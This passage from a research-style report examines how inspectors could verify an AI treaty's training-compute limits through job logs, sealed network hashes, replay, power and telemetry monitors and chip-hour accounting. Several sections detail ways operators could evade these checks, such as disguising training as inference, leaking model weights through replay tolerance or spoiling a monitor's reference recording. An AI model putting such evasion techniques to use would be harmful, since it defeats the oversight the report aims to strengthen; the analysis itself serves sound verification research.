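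Giving inspectors access to the code and data in a job would be a larger change than giving them a list of jobs with chip counts and durations. The list would extend an existing practice, while access to code and data would be a new one. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers cannot currently verify the details of a customer's code or data without looking at them directly. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of American constitutional law, examines the civil liberties problems that arise when governments compel access to users' encrypted data. It treats such access as a demand for more than usage or transaction records.

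### Too many records and too few readers

Inspectors don't need to read most of a facility's job log, because the number of chips limits how many large jobs there can be. A facility with 10,000 chips could produce far more log entries than a team of inspectors could read, but it has only 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A job that trained an existing model past the 10^23 FLOP cap would use at least 14,000 chip-hours, so the month's log could contain at most 514 jobs of that size, including ordinary inference services.

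| Size of run | Chip-hours at the draft's rate | Chip-hours at full theoretical speed | Most jobs of at least the full-speed size in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | 1,400 | 5,142 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 14,000 | 514 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 280,000 | 140,000 | 51 |

Sorting log entries by size would miss a run that the operator had split into small jobs. Inspectors could instead sample chip-hours, picking a chip and an hour at random and requiring the operator to show what that chip was running then. A run of 280,000 chip-hours makes up 3.9% of the month's chip-hours however finely the operator divides it. With 76 random picks, inspectors would sample it at least once about 95% of the time. For a run of 28,000 chip-hours, they would need about 770 picks for the same chance. The method works only if the operator produces the true record and the inspectors can recognise training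 from it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests spot checks for less risky activities, continuous monitoring for riskier ones, and no checks on small customers. It compares requests for further evidence to selective tax audits.

Skill may be a tighter constraint than volume. Multiplying chips by hours takes little training, but judging whether unfamiliar code trains a model takes an expert, especially if the programmer has tried to disguise its purpose. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections of AI developers would need specialists in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that their proposed treaty would restrict. The treaty would end much of that research, so some of these people might be available as inspectors.

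Inspectors could also avoid reading the same code twice. Scher and Thiergart describe a list of approved code for specific uses, such as running a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a particular type of server. Their chips would refuse to run anything else, which would require new hardware. Inspectors could use a similar list without new hardware, by setting aside jobs that match approved code and reading only the rest. Article IV treats permitted training similarly, with the technical body approving a set of small changes in advance.

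Even a short list of exceptions would expose some of an operator's most valuable code to foreign experts. Anyone able to judge whether that code breaks the treaty could probably also learn from it, so operators have reason to look for ways for inspectors to test records without reading them.

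## The case for sealed records that inspectors test without reading

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. An operator can therefore keep a record private and give inspectors only its hash. If the inspectors ask about the record a month later, a trusted computer hashes whatever the operator produces and compares the result with the original hash. A match shows that the operator has not changed the record since handing over the hash.

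Hashing a record doesn't show that it was true to begin with. An operator could write "inference" in the job log during a training run and then hash the log. Proposals for sealed records therefore add two safeguards. A device on the facility's network cables produces the hashes, so the operator cannot choose what to seal. Trusted computers also replay a sample of the declared work to check that it produces the recorded data. Inspectors learn whether the sample passed but do not see the code, model weights or users' questions.

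### From a user's request to a verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, follows a single user's request through the whole procedure. The request enters the facility over a cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable hashes the data in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. The tap does not interpret the data, so it treats a user's question and a software update alike.

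The tap sends each hash to both sides, and each side records when it arrives. The tap doesn't add a time stamp, because someone who had tampered with the tap could hide a message in the time stamp's last digits. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else, then stores the full data with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

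Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to account for them. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers, along with the settings needed to repeat the work. These computers check the data against the hashes, run the model again on the same request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They can also check whether the work was inference or training, and whether the model is on an approved list.

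The operator's side, the inspectors' side and a third party each supply a set of these computers, and the sets' outputs must match before any result leaves the room. If the sample passes, the inspectors might receive only the list of hashes they challenged. Arms-control researchers have built simpler devices on the same principle that analyse radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

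An operator who cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge. A replay that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya does not settle how to investigate such cases. This gap is serious because an operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the treaty would soon fail if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating.

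### What has changed since Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this approach for large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in memory, for inspectors to retrieve later. The owner would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. States would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

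The newer proposals still check a computation against evidence fixed earlier, but they collect that evidence from cables instead of chips. Inspectors then don't have to trust firmware on the operator's hardware, and states can add taps to existing facilities.

Cankaya also wants the evidence to identify every pass through a model, not only those in training, because future agreements might restrict which models a state runs and what it uses them for. A limit on training FLOP requires less detail, but a state could disguise a training run as inference, so inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would still need to test inference records.

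### A tap that neither side has to trust

Inspectors would suspect that a tap built by the operator left data out, and the operator would suspect that one built by the inspectors stole secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which each side relies only on its own processors.

Their device sits between the facility's internal network and the outside world. Incoming traffic is usually encrypted, so they place the device just behind the gateway that decrypts it. Every cable carrying information in or out must pass through such a device, and the facility must have no other means of communication.

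Before hashing anything, the device removes places where the operator could hide a message. The sender can choose some of the values in each packet's header, and choosing between two port numbers, for example, transmits one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day. The device replaces these values with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them cannot carry a code.

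The inspectors' processor then hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes out over an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator's equipment also retransmits the hashes with new timing, in case the inspectors' processor was signalling through its laser. A second splitter lets that processor check that the operator passed the hashes on unchanged. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical components, which they can examine under a microscope.

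Hashes can still reveal very short pieces of text. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so inspectors who received a separate hash for every token could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

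They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small bill for parts. This estimate excludes guarding the building, searching it for hidden transmitters and running the facility for replays. Their design does not cover the replay procedure, deciding whether declared work is permitted, or searching for undeclared facilities.

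### How many records inspectors need to test

If a fraction p of the records is false, k records picked independently at random are all true with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1% of records are false. The chance that all 3,200 tested records are true is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so inspectors would find a false record about 96% of the time.

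The example facility's 10,000 chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, or 0.32%. If the operator covered those hours with false records, then by the same formula 935 challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The number of challenges needed depends on the share of false records, not the size of the facility, so it would be the same for a site ten times larger with ten times as much hidden work.

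| False records | Share of all records | Challenges | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Cankaya and colleagues | 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| A 10^24 FLOP run in a year of chip-hours | 0.32% | 935 | 95% |
| The same run, if a challenge exposes only half of the false records it hits | 0.32% | 1,870 | 95% |
| A 200 GB model in a month of outgoing traffic | 0.002% | 155,000 | 95% |

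*All rows except the first are calculations for the example facility.*

These results assume that every chip-hour has a record, that the records cover equal amounts of work, and that the operator cannot predict which ones inspectors will choose. The first two rows also assume that a challenge always exposes a false record. If inspectors wait a year before sampling, they may find the run long after it finished. Sampling each month takes 76 picks, or 912 over the year, so inspectors can detect the run earlier with almost no extra sampling.

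The last row shows that detection depends on what inspectors count. A network tap records data rather than chip-hours, and the finished model in the example is only 200 GB. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second, each sent in about 200 bytes of packaging. At that rate the facility would send out about 10.4 petabytes (PB), or 10.4 million GB, a month. If the operator disguised the model as ordinary answers, 3,200 challenges would have only a 6% chance of finding any of it.

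Most of that traffic is formatting data. If the facility sent only the tokens, at 17 bits each, its monthly traffic would shrink to about 110 TB. The model would then make up 0.18% of the traffic, and 3,200 challenges would have a 99.7% chance of finding part of the model. An agreement on sealed records would therefore need to specify how the facility formats its traffic and how many challenges inspectors may make.

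### A data centre under joint control

The replays need a place where neither side can spy on the other. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a "neutral mutually verified data center" for this purpose. It would preferably be in a third country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the hardware and guard the building, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site.

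The operator would send its records there in encrypted form. Computers inside would check them against the earlier hashes and run the inspectors' tests. The inspectors could keep these tests secret so the operator couldn't prepare for them. Both sides would see the results, and the computers would then delete the data. If automated tests could not settle a dispute, human assessors might examine some of the material and report only a yes or a no. But the assessors can't be made to forget what they have read. Harack and colleagues consider isolating them for years afterwards but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

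Cankaya would instead put the replay computers inside the operator's own facility, perhaps in as few as three racks, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. But every monitored facility would then need its own replay room, where computers from the inspectors' side would process the operator's most valuable data. A neutral site would leave fewer rooms to guard, but a break-in there could expose the secrets of several states.

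Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that training spread across many sites will be efficient and that a treaty might cover military AI. An agreement with narrower aims might be possible sooner. But their optimism depends on the neutral data centre, and they acknowledge that its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call its feasibility "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

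Five years from the report's publication is 2030. A training ban that began before then would need a fallback, such as the draft treaty's power-down rule.

### When a replay does not match

Running the same model twice on the same request can give slightly different results. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences sometimes change which token the model chooses. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, the operator can use them to hide information.

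Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token even when inspectors replay the answers. A facility with 200,000 GPUs at full load could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The example facility could leak 2 megabits a second, so its 200 GB model would take about nine days. These are worst-case figures, which assume that every chip is busy and that the operator controls all the answers. Even so, hiding data in answers is by far the largest leak they identify through the device. An operator who faked hardware failures to send signals could transmit only about one kilobit a day from the larger facility.

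The best remedy is to make replays exact. Cankaya thinks this requires knowing the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes during inference, and the operator can log it as a single number. The replay computers can then reproduce the original order of the arithmetic, even on different hardware.

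Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 for exactly repeatable computation in a much larger model, apparently with little loss of performance. Most of this evidence concerns inference, which matters more here because a facility that claims to do only inference should have no training to replay.

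Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it, might eventually replace the replay computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 935 proofs would occupy one GPU for about nine days, which is feasible. But these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so inspectors could not use them to check for an exact match.

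### Storing a year of traffic

The operator has to keep the original data for as long as inspectors may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a facility with 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 PB a year, and that disks to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the facility. The example facility would send out a tenth as much, at most 126 PB a year, and its disks would cost about €2.25 million. Servers, backups and electricity would cost extra.

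The volume is probably an overestimate, because most of it is the same packaging repeated for every token. An operator could store only the tokens, about 1.3 PB a year, and rebuild the packaging when challenged. However, Cankaya cautions that researchers do not know what else flows in and out of AI data centres. Software, stored files and remote maintenance sessions would pass through the taps, and the operator would have to keep or reproduce that data too.

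The inspectors need to store only hashes. With a separate hash for every token, the example facility would produce 20 PB of hashes a year, but hashing 150 packets together would reduce this to about 130 TB. Larger groups make each challenge more work, because the replay computers have to reproduce everything the hash covers. With one hash a month, they would have to repeat the whole month's work for a single challenge.

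### Training that never leaves the site

Cankaya and colleagues say their tap at the edge of the facility is meant to prevent the results of training from getting out unnoticed. It does not stop anyone from training a model inside. In the example, the operator could bring in training text disguised as users' requests, train for 28 hours and leave the finished model on the facility's own disks. The state could then use the model there and send out only short, valuable answers. Those few answers might be the only false content in the network hashes.

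The clearest sign would be missing work, because 10,000 chips would have answered no users for 28 hours. The operator might declare those chips idle, or run the training on 500 chips while the others carried on as usual. Replays can help because they show how much chip time the declared work required. For compute accounting, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing this with the total that inspectors estimate from their own sensors, such as power meters. Inspectors therefore still need physical measurements to show that no work is missing from the sealed records.

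Taps inside the facility would reveal more. Cankaya suggests that the monitored area could be as small as a few hundred chips for inference. If each of the example facility's 78 groups of 128 chips had its own tap, the corrections exchanged during any training across groups would have to pass the taps. A single group could still reach the treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about nine days without sending anything out. Tapping the much faster links within a group would be expensive, and engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

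Inspectors could also erase what the chips hold. In a memory wipe, they fill all of a group's memory with random data, then check random positions to confirm that no free space remains. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole group would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. A weekly wipe would interrupt a nine-day run unless the operator first copied the model elsewhere, and that copy would have to pass the tap. Cankaya treats memory wipes as optional, and experiments with them are at an early stage.

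All of these measures fail if the facility has a hidden radio or can send signals along its power lines. Cankaya recommends jamming and filters, and aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second instead of trying to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a 200 GB model would take about 50 years, but sending a short answer from that model would take only seconds.

### What has yet to be built

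Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. That is fast enough for the example facility's maximum of 4 GB, or 32 gigabits, a second. But Cankaya and colleagues describe their own design as conceptual and say it still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 800 times too slow for the example facility.

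Putting the parts together is harder. Cankaya notes that no one has yet built the packet-cleaning function into fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require because they are harder to tamper with than software. It is also unclear how the device should raise an alarm if the two sides' processors disagree, how both sides could install it securely, and who would supply its power. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop small, jointly secured computer clusters. They expect that states could evade network taps used for monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

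Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, whereas Harack and colleagues allow five years. Part of the difference is that taps could be manufactured quickly, while two rival states would need much longer to attack the system, repair it and convince themselves that it works. Cankaya and colleagues think a first test would need only one inference server, one tap and one replay server, so it would be cheap. It could show whether hashing and replay work together on real traffic, but testing whether a hostile state could evade them would require a guarded building and a team trying to cheat.

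## How much records add to detecting prohibited training

Inspectors who could neither read nor test an operator's records would have to rely on sensors. In experiments published in 2026, researchers measured how reliably sensors and chip readings reveal training, including training they had disguised as other work. These results are a baseline for judging records, which help only if they reveal runs that sensors would miss or let inspectors resolve doubtful readings.

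### Sensors without records

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings with their current probe on the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The recordings covered 17 openly available models, each doing both training and inference, and 25 conditions without AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier, which sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power draw at the end of a step, when the weights are updated.

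Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. To imitate an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. A second test, which looks for the dip in power, raised that figure to at least 98%. They set this test so that it wrongly flagged none of their ordinary recordings, but it might still flag permitted work that they did not record.

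The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. With the largest slowdown, a run that normally takes the example facility 28 hours would take about 91, a delay that a determined state could accept.

One meter on a facility's incoming supply would be much easier to install than 10,000 probes. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their method caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small tests, models trained with this disguise also needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality, which would stretch a 28-hour run to between 54 and 103 hours and give inspectors more time to notice it.

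Those figures are for a run that dominates the facility's workload. The main run took 90% of the AI workload's peak power in the standard simulation, and the smallest share Kimpson and colleagues tried was 20%. A run on 500 of the example facility's 10,000 chips would account for about 5%. It might never show up on the facility's main meter, so inspectors would need meters on individual racks, or the job log.

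### Readings reported by the chips

If the operator passed on the chips' own telemetry, inspectors could check every chip without fitting any probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the newest data-centre chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When trained on eight of the chip types, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth.

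Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. When they trained it on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the remaining one, it detected 92% of the disguised training on average. It detected 43% in the hardest case, where the attacker could study the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Detection was at least 99.6% when the disguised training ran on several chips at once, which is closer to what a prohibited run would look like. But Rahman and Tajdari tested those disguises before they let the attacker study the classifier.

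Nine slow readings therefore did no better against the hardest disguise than one fast probe. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different chips, models and disguises, but it suggests that telemetry would add little to detection for inspectors who can fit probes. It would add much more for inspectors without access to the cables, if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware stops the operator from changing them.

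False alarms become a problem at the scale of a whole facility. The telemetry classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second periods without training. If all 10,000 chips did permitted work for a day, it would raise about 880,000 false alarms. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on hundreds of chips for hours. But one unusual inference service might do the same. With a job log, inspectors could see that all the flagged chips were running that service, and examine one job instead of hundreds of chips.

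### Recording the permitted work first

Inspectors could instead monitor a chip by comparing the current it draws with a reference recording of its permitted work, as in Kimpson's method. They need no examples of training to do this. They use one part of the recording to build a statistical model of normal work, which gives a reading a higher score the less it resembles that work. They use the other part to choose the score at which the monitor flags a reading. The monitor raises an alarm when it flags three out of five successive readings.

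Kimpson tested this on one H200 GPU. The permitted activity was processing users' prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, whether or not Kimpson had disguised it. In a separate test, Kimpson hid episodes of training within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that could be scored, typically within three seconds of the start. The shortest of these lasted about five seconds.

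The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and did inference for less than half an hour. With so little inference data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even at the observed rate of one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

Recording a facility's own work seems to make a large difference. Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp trained on their recordings. One mistook all of the permitted prompt reading for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed all of the hidden training that looked most like inference. A classifier that Kimpson trained on the monitored chip, using examples that included the declared work, detected all of that hidden training. The recordings came from different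 sessions and workloads, so the comparison is not clean, but it supports giving inspectors at least brief access to the work they will later monitor.

That access has to cover all the permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. He recorded three kinds of work with one model, whereas a commercial facility might run dozens of models under changing loads. Inspectors would need a complete list of these jobs, which they could most naturally get from the job log. They would also have to record on several days. In a rougher test with short recordings, a monitor using a reference from one session wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation from other days.

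An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and its scores could not distinguish that work from training. To find out what the chip had done, inspectors with only the probe would need the operator's explanation and some way to check it.

The experiment did not test the hardest conditions. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, about one six-hundredth the size of the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier examples. No adversary adapted a disguise to the monitor, and the recordings did not include the kind of disguise that had worked best in the two previous studies.

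### When the reference recording is wrong

Inspectors make the reference on the operator's own chips, so the operator could spoil it. Honest mistakes can spoil it too. Kimpson changed the recordings in several ways to test whether inspectors would notice.

Some faults are obvious. When he left idle time and prompt reading out of both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors could not use such a monitor, but they would know it needed fixing.

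Other faults produce a monitor that seems to work perfectly. In one test, idle time was missing from the first part of the reference but present in the second. The statistical model had been fitted without idle readings, so it gave them high scores, which pushed up the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Training in either part of the reference can have a similar effect.

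One safeguard is to run some known training and check that the monitor flags it. This exposes some of the silent faults:

| Fault in the reference | Alarms on permitted work | Hidden training | Result of a test with known training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes detected | Passes |
| Permitted work missing from both parts | Almost constant while that work runs | Hard to distinguish from the false alarms | Not needed, because the alarms reveal the fault |
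| Permitted work missing from the first part only | None | All 188 episodes missed | Exposes the fault: the monitor flags 0.17% of known training |
| Training makes up about 5% of the second part | Fewer than usual | Best-hidden run missed | Misses the fault: the monitor still flags over 99% of known training |
| Training makes up 7% of the first part | Fewer than usual | Full fine-tuning missed | Should expose the fault if the test uses full fine-tuning |

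The fourth fault is the most worrying. The monitor still flags ordinary training, which looks very unlike inference, but misses training that looks more like inference. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with training that closely resembles the permitted work. He also wants inspectors to witness the recording, under conditions that prevent the operator from training.

Because the operator controls the software, watching the chip from outside would not be enough to establish that the recorded job is inference. Inspectors could read the job's code, or trusted computers could test the code without showing it to the inspectors. Either way, a method that relies on inspectors' own sensors still needs some evidence from inside the machine at the start.

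### What rerunning the declared work adds to a power meter

The draft treaty limits the amount of training, so inspectors also need to measure how much computation was done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a chip could do without a power meter detecting it.

A meter measures energy, but the energy used per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this 25-fold difference came from the number format, and some from the values that the chip multiplied. Inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the declared work used a lot of energy per operation. If it used less, the rest of the metered energy could have powered hidden work.

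Two things limit the hidden work: the spare energy and the spare time on the chip. If h is the fraction of the chip's capacity that declared work uses, the limit is the smaller of these two amounts:

- spare energy: h × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) ÷ lowest hidden cost, plus an allowance for uncertain background power;
- spare time: (1 − h) × the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one.

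Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a range of 1.09, and the least energy-intensive hidden operation uses 0.51. The worst case is when declared work uses 42% of capacity. Spare energy then allows hidden work of 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.90, plus 0.26 for background power, a total of 1.16. Spare time allows 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16, because hidden work in 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast. Meter readings therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in 16-bit numbers.

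That figure is an upper limit, and real schedules may not be able to reach it. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping total energy use within what honest work could have used.

Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. This lowers the upper limit from 1.16 to 0.34, assuming the inspectors' chips and the operator's differ only slightly. But inspectors also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, since it affects the energy used per operation. Without that, the limit stays at about 1. No method of checking clock speed is ready to use.

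The lowest energy use for hidden work, 0.51 picojoules, is for multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. Kimpson and colleagues measured at least 2.53 picojoules for layers from a real language model. With that figure, the limit after a rerun falls to 0.071. They do not report the limit for these layers without a rerun, but their formula gives about 0.40.

| What inspectors have | Limit if hidden operations are as cheap as possible | Limit if they cost as much as real model layers |
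|---|---|---|
| Power meter and a confirmed number format | 1.16 (30 runs a month) | 0.40 (10 runs a month) |
| The same, with declared work rerun and clock speed known | 0.34 (9 runs a month) | 0.071 (1.8 runs a month) |

*Numbers of 10^24 FLOP runs are calculations for the example facility, and so is the 0.40. An H100 working at full speed in 16-bit numbers would take about 280,000 chip-hours for each run.*

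If hidden work takes as much compute as real model layers, rerunning the declared work reduces the room for hidden work to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Inspectors can do this only if they have the code and data for the declared work, or if trusted computers can use them. Nobody has to read the code and data during the rerun, so sealed records could in principle provide the same benefit.

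Even the best case in the table, a limit of 0.059, allows about 1.5 prohibited runs a month. Kimpson and colleagues reach it by also assuming that the chip never cools down to its lowest idle power. They estimate that trusted measurements of background power would lower the limit to 0.030, or about 0.8 of a run. These figures all come from A100s in one computing cluster. The conversion to runs assumes that 10,000 H100s behave like many copies of that chip, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet worked out how to extend their limit to a whole facility.

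### Accounting for the facility's chip-hours

A meter has to detect hidden work directly, whereas compute accounting rules it out by showing that declared work used up the available capacity. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this approach as medium and thought it could be ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it.

Inspectors could count the hours chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter for each server, and calculate how many of those hours the declared work should have taken. They could instead estimate the total number of operations from power readings, although the estimate would be subject to the uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Or they could check that each chip's sensor readings match the pattern expected from its declared job, which would resemble Kimpson's monitor on a far larger scale.

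For the first method, Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × its assumed efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful operations. Training commonly reaches about 50%, but Baker and colleagues report a range from below 1% to around 90% across workloads and hardware. Inspectors have to choose a figure, and small errors in it matter.

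At the example facility, an error of two percentage points in the efficiency that inspectors assume is enough to hide a prohibited run or make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose they assume 50%, and the operator declares enough inference to fill all 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month at that efficiency. If its chips actually reached 52%, the work would take only 6.92 million chip-hours and leave about 277,000 free, roughly what a run of 10^24 FLOP needs (about 280,000). If an honest operator's chips reached only 48%, it would have done 4% less work than the inspectors expected, so 288,000 chip-hours would seem to be missing.

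Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation, so that inspectors can assume a high figure without accusing honest operators. Job records would also help if they contain the details needed for a replay, because inspectors could then time a sample on similar chips instead of guessing the efficiency.

An operator could also hide the prohibited run by reporting its chip-hours as time when chips were idle or awaiting repair. The run takes 3.9% of a month's chip-hours, equal to 389 of 10,000 chips being out of use all month. It takes only 0.32% of a year's chip-hours, equal to 32 chips out of use all year, which an operator would hardly need to explain.

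Normal variation in the speed of working chips is large by comparison. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of one large training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In the example facility, 1–2% of annual capacity is 0.9 to 1.8 million chip-hours, enough for three to six prohibited runs. For a single month, it is 72,000 to 144,000 chip-hours, a quarter to half of what one run needs. An annual account would therefore be too imprecise to rule out a single run, but a monthly account might work if inspectors could explain most of the other losses.

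Checking every month does not remove the problem, because an operator can train slowly and use a small share of each month's capacity. The size of the unexplained share determines how long the run has to take:

| Unexplained share of chip-hours | Equivalent number of chips | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 3.9% | 389 | 3 days | 30 days |
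| 1% | 100 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 0.32% | 32 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

*Calculations for the example facility at the draft treaty's training speed.*

Better accounting therefore slows a prohibited run more than it prevents one. If inspectors reduce the unexplained share from 10% to 1%, a run that would have taken 12 days takes almost four months, giving sensors, visits and informants more chances to expose it. Accounting does less to enforce the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because an operator could exceed that cap in 12 days with 1% of the chips. Limits on data rates would not stop such a run either, since its 100 chips would fit within one of the facility's groups of 128.

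Physical measurements work well for checking whether chips are idle. Kimpson's monitor easily distinguished an idle chip from one that was training. Inspectors could also ask the operator to keep spare and broken chips switched off in separate, metered racks. The 389 chips would fill about 49 servers.

### What a log can exclude by itself

A complete job log makes the accounting much simpler because it lists the chip-hours each job used. Inspectors can add them up without estimating efficiency or converting energy into operations. If named jobs account for 97% of the month's chip-hours, the other 3% is 216,000 chip-hours, too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP at the draft treaty's speed. At the chips' full theoretical speed, though, the run would need only 140,000. Inspectors could rule it out at any possible speed only if the log accounted for just over 98% of the month's chip-hours. They would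 also have to carry the unexplained hours forward, because two months at 3% would leave 432,000.

For the lower cap, even 98% would be far from enough. At full speed, further training could reach 10^23 FLOP in 14,000 chip-hours, or 0.19% of the month's total. About 19 chips sitting idle all month would account for the same number of chip-hours, so a log could rule out such a run only at a facility with almost no spare or broken hardware.

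This reasoning rules out only work that is missing from the log. If the operator records a training run as inference, the log will still account for all its chip-hours. Inspectors would have to look for contradictions between the log and other evidence, such as sensor readings that do not match the declared job, or a rerun that finishes much sooner than the original. They could choose jobs at random from the log for these checks.

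Unlike the sensors in these experiments, old job records and storage logs cover the time before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have no readings of their own from that period to check the records against, so they would depend heavily on the operator having kept them honestly.

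## Whether an inspected state's records and firmware can be believed

The main objection to giving inspectors access to records is that the operator writes them and a state can alter them, so inspectors who rely on them may become more confident than they should be. An operator has plenty of time to rewrite its old job records before inspectors arrive, and it can still enter false ones afterwards.

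### Who writes the records and who can change them

Operators write the most informative records, such as job logs, storage logs and network settings, but outsiders hold some others. A customer who rents chips has invoices, the chip maker has sales records, and the electricity company has meter readings. An operator acting alone couldn't change those records, but a government might be able to. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all work together under government direction. In such cases, inspectors lose many of the usual reasons for trusting any of these parties.

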